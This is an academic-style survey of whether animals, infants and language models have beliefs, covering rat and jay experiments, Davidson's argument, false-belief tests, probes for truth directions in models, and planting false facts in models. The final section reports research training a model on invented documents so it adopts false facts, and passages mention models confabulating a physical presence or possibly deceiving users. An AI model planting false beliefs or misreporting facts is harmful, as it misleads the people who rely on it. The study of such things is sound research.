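The rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the final test that pressing led to something nasty, since no food came. They had to have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they learned later about the food. If earlier rewards had only created a habit of pressing, disliking the food should have made no difference until they tasted it again.

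Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1985) trained each rat to perform two actions for two different foods, then made one food unpleasant. The rats mainly cut back on the action that had produced that food, so they had learned which action led to which food. Hammond (1980) tested whether rats are also sensitive to what pressing a lever achieves. He let thirsty rats press for water, then began to supply it just as often when they didn't press. The rats pressed less, although a press was as likely as before to be followed by water.

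An animal may also keep performing an action after it no longer wants the outcome. Adams reported in 1982 that rats rewarded for 500 lever presses, unlike rats rewarded for 100, kept pressing after the food had been made unappealing to them. Later experiments haven't always found this effect of long training. But if Adams was right, one rat may press because of what it has learned about the food, while another presses from habit, like the forgetful driver on his way to the bridge.

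A sceptic can explain the main result by two associations. The lever makes the rat think of the food, and the thought of the food now disgusts it, so it stops pressing. On this account, the rat never thinks that pressing *produces* food. Hammond's result is harder to explain so simply, though psychologists have proposed associative explanations for it too. But a functionalist doesn't have to rule out associations. The rat has a state that came from experience, combines with what it currently wants, and changes what it does in a new situation, which is a large part of the role of a belief. The state also seems to meet Dretske's conditions for belief, unlike the magnets in bacteria. It probably enters into far fewer inferences than the driver's belief about the bridge, so the functionalist has to decide how much of the role is enough.

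### Davidson's argument from language

If Davidson is right, no experiment of this kind could show that a rat has beliefs. His main argument comes from *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals*. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
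3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

Step 1 is fairly safe, since it is hard to see how an animal could want or fear something without believing anything. Davidson supports step 2 with an example of surprise. Suppose a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must stop believing that the coin is there and also recognise that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, and so must understand that beliefs can be wrong.

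This may be a good description of surprise, but it doesn't show that every believer can be surprised in this way. A simpler creature might just replace one belief with another when the world changed or it found that something was missing. It would correct its mistake without ever thinking that it had been wrong. Malcolm, who agreed with Davidson that some kinds of thought require language, said that the dog could think the cat was up the oak but couldn't reflect on that thought.

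For step 3, Davidson compares a believer to someone fixed to one spot, who can see in which direction things lie but needs a second point of view to work out how far away they are. Similarly, he suggests, we get the idea of a world that may differ from how we take it to be by communicating with someone else about the same things. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get it. Roskies objects that two creatures could attend to the same thing and act on it together without speaking. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's considerations show at most that a thinker must be *able* to take part in such exchanges, not that she must already have done so.

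Roskies also uses Davidson's point about surprise against him. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies takes this as surprise, and concludes that infants grasp the difference between how they took things to be and how they are, long before they can talk. But infants could look longer because the scene doesn't match what they expected, without thinking about their expectation. Davidson could therefore deny that this is surprise in his sense, but he would still have to explain why an infant who expects two toys doesn't believe there are two.

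### Expecting someone else to be wrong

Psychologists have tested whether infants and apes have the concept of belief. In the standard test for children, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it while he is away. Most three-year-olds say Maxi will look for it where it is now, and children usually start to give the right answer, the cupboard, at around four.

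Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) designed a false-belief test without words for 15-month-olds. The infants watched a woman put a toy in a green box. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box when she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box than the green one, as though they expected her to reach where she wrongly thought the toy was. When she had seen it move, they looked longer if she reached into the green box. Perner and Ted Ruffman replied that the infants might be using a rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them, without any idea of what she believed.

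Other studies record where subjects look just before someone acts. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. The man went away, and the costumed figure moved and then left. When the man came back to hit a haystack with a stick, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect the figure to be. The figure had gone, so they couldn't have been looking for it.

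In a 2019 follow-up by Kano and colleagues, the man stood behind a screen that looked the same to all the apes from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through it, and others that they couldn't. Only the apes that had found it opaque tended to expect him to look in the wrong place. A simple rule about what the man's eyes were facing wouldn't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same film.

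Attempts to repeat the work with people have been discouraging. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four well-known tasks that use anticipatory looking. Only one reliably gave the original result, and it stopped doing so once they removed some flaws in its design. Dora Kampis and colleagues (2021) repeated a 2007 study of two-year-olds in two laboratories and did not find the original effect, even though two of the original researchers took part. ManyBabies 2, a large international project, therefore began with the simpler question of whether toddlers and adults look in different places depending on whether a character knows where something is. Even a clear positive result would leave open whether toddlers understand *false* belief. Adults certainly know that people can be ignorant, so if they failed the test, the method would presumably be at fault.

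All these studies test whether an infant or ape attributes beliefs to someone else, not whether it has beliefs itself. A chimpanzee that had no idea what the man thought could still believe that the figure had gone. The studies bear on the subject's own beliefs only if step 2 of Davidson's argument is true, and Roskies shows that his argument faces a problem whatever the results. If 15-month-olds understand false belief, they do so with very little language, which counts against step 3. If children don't understand it until they are four, then step 2 implies that a three-year-old who says her ball is under the bed doesn't believe that it is.

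Davidson could avoid this by saying that belief requires a weaker concept than the one Maxi's story tests. Roskies thinks the weaker concepts Davidson might mean don't seem to require language. Chimpanzees, for instance, take account of what others can see. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees preferred to go for food that a dominant rival couldn't see. This doesn't show that the chimpanzees think of the rival as having beliefs. But Davidson needs a concept that every talking two-year-old has and that no creature without language could have, and he doesn't identify one.

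Davidson's reluctance to attribute beliefs to creatures without language is also odd for an interpretationist. He wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who never spoke, and, as Roskies points out, animals do many things that we can interpret as sensible. Dennett readily interprets them that way. Davidson's method starts from the sentences a speaker accepts, but this may be a fact about the method rather than about belief.

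### What would show a stored belief, or a felt one?

Fodor's version of representationalism needs an inner language but not a public one, so dogs' inability to talk doesn't count against their having beliefs. Evidence that an animal stores separate pieces of information and can combine them would support the view that it has beliefs. The rats that connected two actions with two foods provide some evidence of this kind. Nicola Clayton and Dickinson found more in 1998, in scrub jays that hid worms in one place and peanuts in another. The birds prefer fresh worms, and when they returned after four hours, they searched mainly where they had hidden the worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for the peanuts. The experimenters had removed the food before these tests, so the birds couldn't have smelled it.

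The jays must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. They might store this information in a map with some record of time, so the evidence doesn't show that they store it in sentences. To support the claim that jays have a language of thought, researchers would at least need to find that jays' thoughts are systematic, as Fodor argues people's are.

The introspective criterion requires different evidence. On a conviction theory like Cohen's, an animal must be conscious to have beliefs, but it needn't be able to describe its feelings. Searle's connection principle also requires possible consciousness but not speech. Pompe-Alama, in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, suggests that philosophers exaggerate the role of language because they focus on how it feels to have thoughts. People who experience their own thinking mainly as inner speech may find it hard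 to imagine being convinced of something without words.

A 1995 experiment by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig suggests how researchers might look for such experience without asking for a report. They studied monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could reach accurately for lights on the affected side of their visual field. But when they could also signal that there was no light, they usually did so for lights on that side. People with similar damage can locate things that they say they don't see. So the monkeys seem to have used information about the light although it didn't appear to them that a light was there.

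That experiment concerned seeing, and a test of belief would have to do something similar for what an animal remembers. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys comes closer. After seeing a picture and waiting, the monkeys could take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a worse one. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't avoid, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. They may have felt unsure, but Carruthers would answer that a weak memory could make a monkey less inclined to take the test without its noticing anything about its own mind. For a conviction theorist, the monkey must feel its confidence but needn't think about its memory, and it could make the same choices whether or not it felt confident.

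## Does a language model have beliefs if its behaviour fits them?

Unlike rats and jays, whose actions suggest beliefs they can't tell us about, a language model mostly takes in and produces text. It is a large artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that engineers first train the model on trillions of words of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Given "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. A computer can write whole pages by repeatedly running the model and adding a likely word. Engineers then train the model further on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its answers, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. They also connect models to web browsers, code editors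 and sometimes robots, so that the models can do more than write to people.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a bare model only assigns probabilities to possible next words and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but thinks it misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. He thinks talk of belief becomes more natural as the systems people build around the model do more.

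### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious. Meanwhile, we will want a convenient way to say how a chatbot is likely to respond, and his term "belief*" provides one because it leaves experience out. A language model believes* that P if, roughly:

1. It consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly.
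2. It often says P, or things that fit with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P is true, or denies what obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it usually says Q or becomes readier to say it later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

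A good chatbot will say that Paris is the capital of France however we word the question. It won't send a tourist to Paris if he wants to see France but avoid its capital, and it won't change its answer just because he asks again. Schwitzgebel finds that models are very stable about common knowledge like this and use it well in inferences, so they may well have this belief. He adds a caution, citing *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, a 2026 paper by Ganapini and colleagues.

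In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then said that manganese is number 25, so the answer must be number 27, "which is iron". Then it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it was simply right or wrong. Cobalt is correct, but the model didn't give either answer consistently enough to believe* it. ChatGPT 4.5 was just as inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs, though many people have no settled view about that.

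Both models are more than a year and a half old, and newer ones are much more capable. The examples show how the conditions work, but they are poor evidence about current models. Schwitzgebel expected the situation to change quickly. He also recommends against looking for an exact point at which belief* begins, since a model need only meet the conditions well enough for our purposes.

Schwitzgebel thinks robots will make this way of talking hard to avoid. Suppose a nursing assistant robot puts some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. We would naturally say that it thought the pills were there, just as we say that Maxi thought his chocolate was in the cupboard. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will change. He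 thinks that, as we now use the word, such a robot would be at best an in-between case.

### Quasi-beliefs, and what has them

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems we talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour meets the interpretationist's condition for believing that P. Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of a new word, not offering a theory of belief. Block's list-searching machine is therefore no objection to him, because saying that it has many quasi-beliefs leaves open whether it has any beliefs.

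Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. This makes the term convenient for describing what a chatbot will do, but showing that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs does not show whether it really believes anything.

We also need to know what has the quasi-beliefs. Suppose the driver tells a chatbot that the bridge is closed and asks for a route to work. In her conversation it recommends the longer road, while in another conversation it sends a stranger over the bridge. Chalmers considers several candidates:

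- **The model.** Both conversations use the same weights, so the model would seem to quasi-believe that the bridge is closed and that it is open. The weights are also only numbers, which do nothing until a computer uses them.
- **The hardware.** One computer may handle many conversations, and a company can move a conversation to another computer between two replies.
- **A virtual copy of the model.** This is a running copy that different computers can keep going in turn. But a company can also switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, and the driver may still seem to be talking to the same thing.
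- **The thread.** This is a series of running copies, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before.

Chalmers chooses the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this kind of thing to an online shopping cart, which is real enough to use even though many computers around the world maintain it. Chalmers draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series in which some people have one set of memories at work and another at home.

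The thread is a good choice of believer for the quasi-belief about the bridge, because only the driver's conversation contains the news. The choice hardly matters for the one about Paris, since all the threads agree. The case is less clear if she asks the chatbot to play a flat-earther, because the same thread continues but now says that the earth is flat. *The Artificial Self* lists the model, the instance and the persona as ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. If personas have quasi-beliefs, the flat-earther is a new believer, but if threads have them, the thread has either changed its quasi-belief on request or started pretending.

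### Does a chatbot act on what it says?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires. They are confident that models represent the world, but find the evidence about these dispositions inconclusive.

One worry is that producing text isn't much of an action. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, one of which can pick up a bag of crisps when asked. They also point out that people do a lot by typing, and that we wouldn't deny beliefs to someone who could do nothing else. This seems right, so the important question is how well the text fits together as the pursuit of a goal.

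Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide some money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but after playing the proposer it asked for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory in dealing with others. But people have written a great deal about the ultimatum game, and a model trained on that writing might imitate a thoughtful player without having any plan of its own.

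Coding agents provide better evidence of belief. These models have access to files and tools, and can divide a large task into steps, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that an agent changed a line because it believed the error was there and wanted the program to work. Imitation explains this behaviour less well, because the agent has to respond to the particular program it is working on.

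Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. Users set the agents' goals, agents typically start each session with no memory of the last one, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of influences, including their training and instructions from the company and the user. Having goals set by users is not very troubling, since an employee can act on her beliefs while doing what her boss asks. The patchwork is more serious, because an interpreter needs a fairly unified set of goals to make sense of what the agent does.

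Whether a system lacks memory depends on how engineers build it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues put in a simulated town, Smallville, in 2023. Each agent had a written record of its observations, and a language model selected the important ones and used them to plan the agent's day. One agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes P if its record contains a sentence that says P. This makes the record close to a literal belief box, though its sentences are in English.

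A related objection comes from Grace Helton, who argues that a belief must be open to revision. People ought to change their minds when they get strong evidence against what they believe, and they can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. But a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can still learn within a conversation. If the driver says that the bridge has reopened, the chatbot will change the route. They concede that this reply may work only for what the model currently represents, not for what it has stored in its weights. In that case, its stored information that Paris is the capital of France would not be a belief, although this looked like the best example of one.

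They think that instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see all its answers as serving one goal. One reply is that each session has its own agent, much as Chalmers says that each thread has its own quasi-beliefs. An agent that plays chess in one session then needn't share the goals of an agent that writes a poem in another. But this reply doesn't help if a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question in one session.

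Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. People do this too. However, if we can explain away any inconsistency as a lie, no pattern of answers could show that the model lacks a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein sensibly ask for more experiments, such as tests of whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when experimenters change the prompt. The instability criticism they cite dates from 2023, so it also needs testing on newer models.

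### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. We can predict what a character in a play will say from her beliefs and desires, without thinking that anybody has them. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) notes that Shanahan and his colleagues meant this mainly as a useful way to talk about chatbots. He also considers a stronger view, on which chatbots are mere role-players and have no mental states at all.

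Role-play is a good description of some of what chatbots say. Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. The copy told people that it had visited an address in person, and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If we took it to believe these things, we would expect it to act in ways that fitted them, but it had no body and so could not.

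But role-play normally involves an actor, whose real beliefs and intentions explain why the character makes sense. If a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, it is hard to see why we can predict it so well by assuming that it has them. One answer is that it has learned to imitate text by people who did have beliefs. Shevlin compares this to a game the Surrealists played, in which each person adds to a drawing after seeing only a small part of it. The result often makes some sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits models that have had only the first stage of training, which tend to drift from one voice to another. It suits current chatbots less well, because they keep a consistent character, look things up and take account of what they find.

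If a model has beliefs, something in it must also stay the same when its role changes. A chatbot playing a burglar who wants to rob the Louvre will still have him go to Paris. The burglar's aims are part of the role, but the information about where the Louvre is does not seem to be. This is some reason to think that what a model relies on in many roles is a better candidate for belief than what it says in any one of them. What a model says about the shape of the earth while playing a flat-earther would then be weak evidence of what it believes.

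### Does it answer to the truth?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) says the easiest argument for machine belief is that language models can tell us the capital of France, so they know what it is, and knowing something entails believing it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue similarly from our habit of saying that chatbots answer questions. According to Millière and Buckner, they hold that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions.

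These arguments rely heavily on everyday words. We also say that a cash machine asks for a number, and nobody concludes that it wants to know the number. Shanahan speaks of knowledge in a bare model much as we might speak of the knowledge in an encyclopedia, which doesn't believe anything. *Are language models rational?* accordingly treats carrying information as insufficient for belief. It distinguishes beliefs from other representations by the standards that make them correct or incorrect, and we can use this idea to argue against machine belief:

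1. A belief is correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false.
2. The standard for a trained system's states depends on what its training rewarded.
3. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true.
4. So its states are correct when they predict text well, and they are not beliefs.

Suppose most people who write about goldfish claim, falsely, that the fish forget everything within seconds. A model that predicts the next word well will produce the same claim. Its prediction is correct, even though a person who believed the claim would be wrong.

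The third step describes only the first stage of training. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that when people rank a chatbot's answers, training also favours inner states that help it to be factually accurate. On a teleosemantic theory, those states could have the function of representing the world, even if the people who rank the answers believe the story about goldfish themselves and reward the chatbot for repeating it. When a pupil learns the same story from her teacher, we say that she has a false belief, rather than a state whose only function is to win the teacher's approval.

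The second step is also doubtful. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for surviving and having children, but it doesn't follow that our beliefs are correct when they help us have children. True beliefs may have been a means to that end. Likewise, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model may represent the world as a means to predicting text, since some grasp of physics would help it predict a physics textbook. A dispositionalist also won't accept that training sets the standard for whether a belief is correct, because on that view anything with the right dispositions believes P and is wrong if P is false. The argument is therefore strongest against bare models, which Shanahan excludes for a different reason.

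A cruder objection is that a chatbot only predicts the next word, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because what shaped a system isn't a full account of what the system does. Shevlin adds that neuroscientists can also describe people without mentioning beliefs, but we don't usually conclude that people have none.

### One answer, several verdicts

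Suppose a chatbot reliably says that Paris is the capital of France and uses this information whenever it is relevant. Philosophers who agree that the chatbot behaves this way could still disagree about whether it believes that Paris is the capital.

| View | What it requires | Does the chatbot believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense functionalism | A state with the usual causes and effects of the belief | Perhaps, though it lacks the usual links to perception and bodily action |
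| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that human psychology gives to belief | Probably not |
| Representationalism | An inner representation with that content, used as a belief | It depends on what is inside |
| Dispositionalism without experience | The right behaviour and inferences | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The right behaviour, inferences and experiences | In between, if it has no experiences |
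| Dennett's interpretationism | Behaviour that we predict best by attributing the belief | Yes |
| Cohen's conviction theory | A disposition to feel that it is true | No, if it has no experiences |

Davidson's theory is harder to apply to chatbots. They use language fluently, as he thought a believer must. But a chatbot that has learned about Paris only from text has had no direct contact with the city, so it seems to have much the same problem as Swampman, although the people who wrote the text did have that contact.

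Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, disagree with this emphasis on internals. They consider current methods of looking inside models too fragile, and want the study of models to start from behaviour.

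Whether a psychofunctionalist would say that a language model has beliefs depends on which features of human psychology she requires. Shevlin takes his examples from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who say that people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence goes against them, and hold some of them more strongly as time passes. A chatbot probably does none of this. But the claim about feeling bad comes from dissonance theory, whose evidence has recently become much weaker, so it is a poor reason to deny that something has beliefs. Requiring a human-like architecture would also rule out beliefs in Block's Martian scientists.

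Shevlin thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. Light-detecting cells work quite differently in vertebrates and insects. A biologist studying vertebrate vision may treat the vertebrate cells as essential to it, but a biologist studying vision in all animals can't. Similarly, psychologists who study human belief can include features peculiar to humans, while someone interested in intelligent systems generally can look for something that people and chatbots share. This division of labour is reasonable, but it only leaves open the possibility of machine belief. Insect and vertebrate vision have an obvious common purpose, whereas we would still have to show that human belief and its counterpart in chatbots have enough in common.

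### Belief by degrees

If we count chatbots as believers, it may be hard to exclude a chess computer, which we can also predict by attributing beliefs. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a chatbot has information about almost everything people write about and can combine it in new ways. He suggests describing how belief-like a system's states are in several respects, instead of treating belief as something a system either has or lacks. These respects might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely the system uses it in inferences, and how much feeling goes with it.

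Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People often hold religious beliefs for life and with strong feeling, but forget where they left their glasses as soon as they pick them up. A chatbot's state about Paris supports inference well but, as far as anyone can tell, has no feeling attached. Its state about the driver's bridge changes quickly in response to what she says, but may disappear when the conversation ends.

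This is similar to Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between belief and has the same strengths and weaknesses. It lets us say exactly how a chatbot resembles a person without first settling what belief is. But philosophers will still disagree about which kinds of resemblance matter most. Someone who thinks belief requires felt conviction won't accept that a high score for inference can make up for a lack of conviction, while Dennett would see no reason to require the feeling.

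## Can beliefs be found inside a language model, or in its reports about itself?

A representationalist would want to look inside a chatbot to decide whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number in the network as it processes a sentence, then change some of those numbers and run the sentence again, which nobody can do with the driver's brain.

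Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside a model partly because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't suit models. An economist can measure how likely someone thinks it is to rain by paying her for an accurate forecast. If she announces a confidence of *x*, one common rule pays her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't, so she can expect the most money by announcing her real confidence. A chatbot can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it. Asking a model what it believes is risky too, because models sometimes state falsehoods very confidently. The blog post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* gives this as a reason to try to read a model's beliefs directly from its internal states.

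### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. To build one that reads truth, they work as follows:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France".
2. They run each sentence through the language model and record the activity at one layer, or stage of processing, usually at the last word. The record, **h**, is a list of thousands of numbers.
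3. They give the probe some of these lists with the labels "true" and "false", but never the sentences themselves. Training finds a weight for each number, together called **w**, and a constant, *b*, that give true sentences high scores and false ones low scores.
4. They test the probe on sentences that they left out of its training.

A common kind of probe turns the score into a probability with this formula:

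P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

The expression **w**·**h** means that one multiplies each number in **h** by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, and training produced the weights (2, −1) and the constant −0.5. If the sentence about Paris produces the activity (1.5, 0.5), its score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. If the sentence about Rome produces (0.2, 0.9), its score is 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, and the probability is 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers often call it a truth direction, because true sentences tend to lie further along it.

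A probe that sorts new sentences well shows that one can work out from the language model's activity whether a sentence is true, but not that the model itself does so. Similarly, a detective might infer from mud on the driver's car that the driver took the longer road, even though the mud had no effect on her route.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activity. In the example, they could add (0.8, −0.4) to the activity for the sentence about Rome, making it (1.0, 0.5). The probe's output would rise from 0.27 to 0.73 whether or not the model uses the information, so researchers need to check whether the model now behaves as though Rome were the capital of France, for instance by sending a tourist there to see the French parliament.

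### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein count a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They compare the condition to Davidson's principle of charity. Lewis's version, which allows for reasonable mistakes, might appeal more to philosophers, but Herrmann and Levinstein think it is much harder to test. A direction that tracked only the length of a sentence would fail, because it would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Poland" the same score. But many directions that have little to do with belief would pass. Researchers have to train a probe on settled facts, and most settled facts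 are also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so the probe may be tracking one of those properties instead of truth.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a probe that gives high scores to both a sentence and its negation fails. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak, though, because everything that is true in a consistent novel also fits together.

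Uniformity requires the same way of decoding to work for different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a failure of uniformity in 2023, in which the truth direction for positively worded sentences about cities could differ from the direction for negatively worded ones. Herrmann and Levinstein say this condition is largely for our benefit. If a model kept track of truth separately for each subject, it would in some sense have beliefs, but we couldn't use a probe trained on cities to find out what it believes about medicine. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who think people's beliefs are in separate fragments, would have no reason to require uniformity of a believer.

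Use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, to someone going out in the rain. Researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella because umbrellas keep people dry, the state fails this requirement, no matter how well a probe can read it. Outside such simple cases, it is hard to say what a false belief should do. True beliefs would help both an honest model and one trying to deceive people, but the two would write very different things.

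### The trouble with "not"

The best-known failure of a truth probe is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on sentences like "Penguins can fly", but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance.

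Later work suggests why. As Friedman and Duede report, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth. One separates true from false sentences in general, while the other is sensitive to whether the sentence is positive or negative. Suppose, to simplify, that the second direction reverses completely when a sentence contains "not", and that a probe trained only on positive sentences adds the two together:

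| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, positive | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False, positive | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This probe separates true sentences from false ones perfectly when they are positive, but it can't when they are negated. Training it on both kinds would make it ignore the direction that reverses under negation. The earlier probes failed because they had picked up the wrong direction, so their failure doesn't rule out a better one.

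### Testing the conditions together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on single attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier words to later ones, and on the residual stream, the running activity to which each layer adds its results.

Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the condition of use, because shifting their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed what they did. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate, though results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

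A functionalist should care most about the result for use. Goldstein and Levinstein had found earlier evidence of use unclear, and without clear evidence, the truth directions might carry information that the model doesn't use. The result for uniformity is harder to interpret, because a direction that researchers can find in varied data may not be one the model relies on for every subject. It is also unclear how much moderate coherence should count against models, because people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either and Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum.

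Even a good probe will sometimes give a different answer from the model's output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) identified three kinds of disagreement, which they called confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. Deception is therefore only one possible explanation, although some researchers concluded from such disagreements that models lie. In many cases the probe did better simply because, when the answer was uncertain, its confidence more closely matched its chance of being right.

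### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

Another way to study what a model believes is to try to give it a new belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers compared three methods: telling the model the false fact in a persuasive prompt, directly editing the parts of the network associated with the true fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

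They first tested whether the model applied the false fact without a reminder, by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and the invented documents both worked well, except on some of the most absurd facts. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

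The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against them for four turns. The models trained on documents usually stuck to the false fact, while the prompted ones often gave it up. Having a trained model reason for longer made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the methods by training models to adopt whatever facts the prompt lists. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave up the facts more easily in a long argument than models trained on documents about one fact.

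Resistance to good arguments can be a sign of belief even if, as Helton says, a believer must be able to change her mind. The driver wouldn't give up her belief that Paris is in France after four turns of clever argument. The right comparison is with how the model defends things it learned in the normal way, and on most facts the models trained on documents behaved similarly.

The least plausible facts produced stranger results. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case. A representationalist could say that the model had stored both this law and the correct inverse square law, and retrieved a different one for each task.

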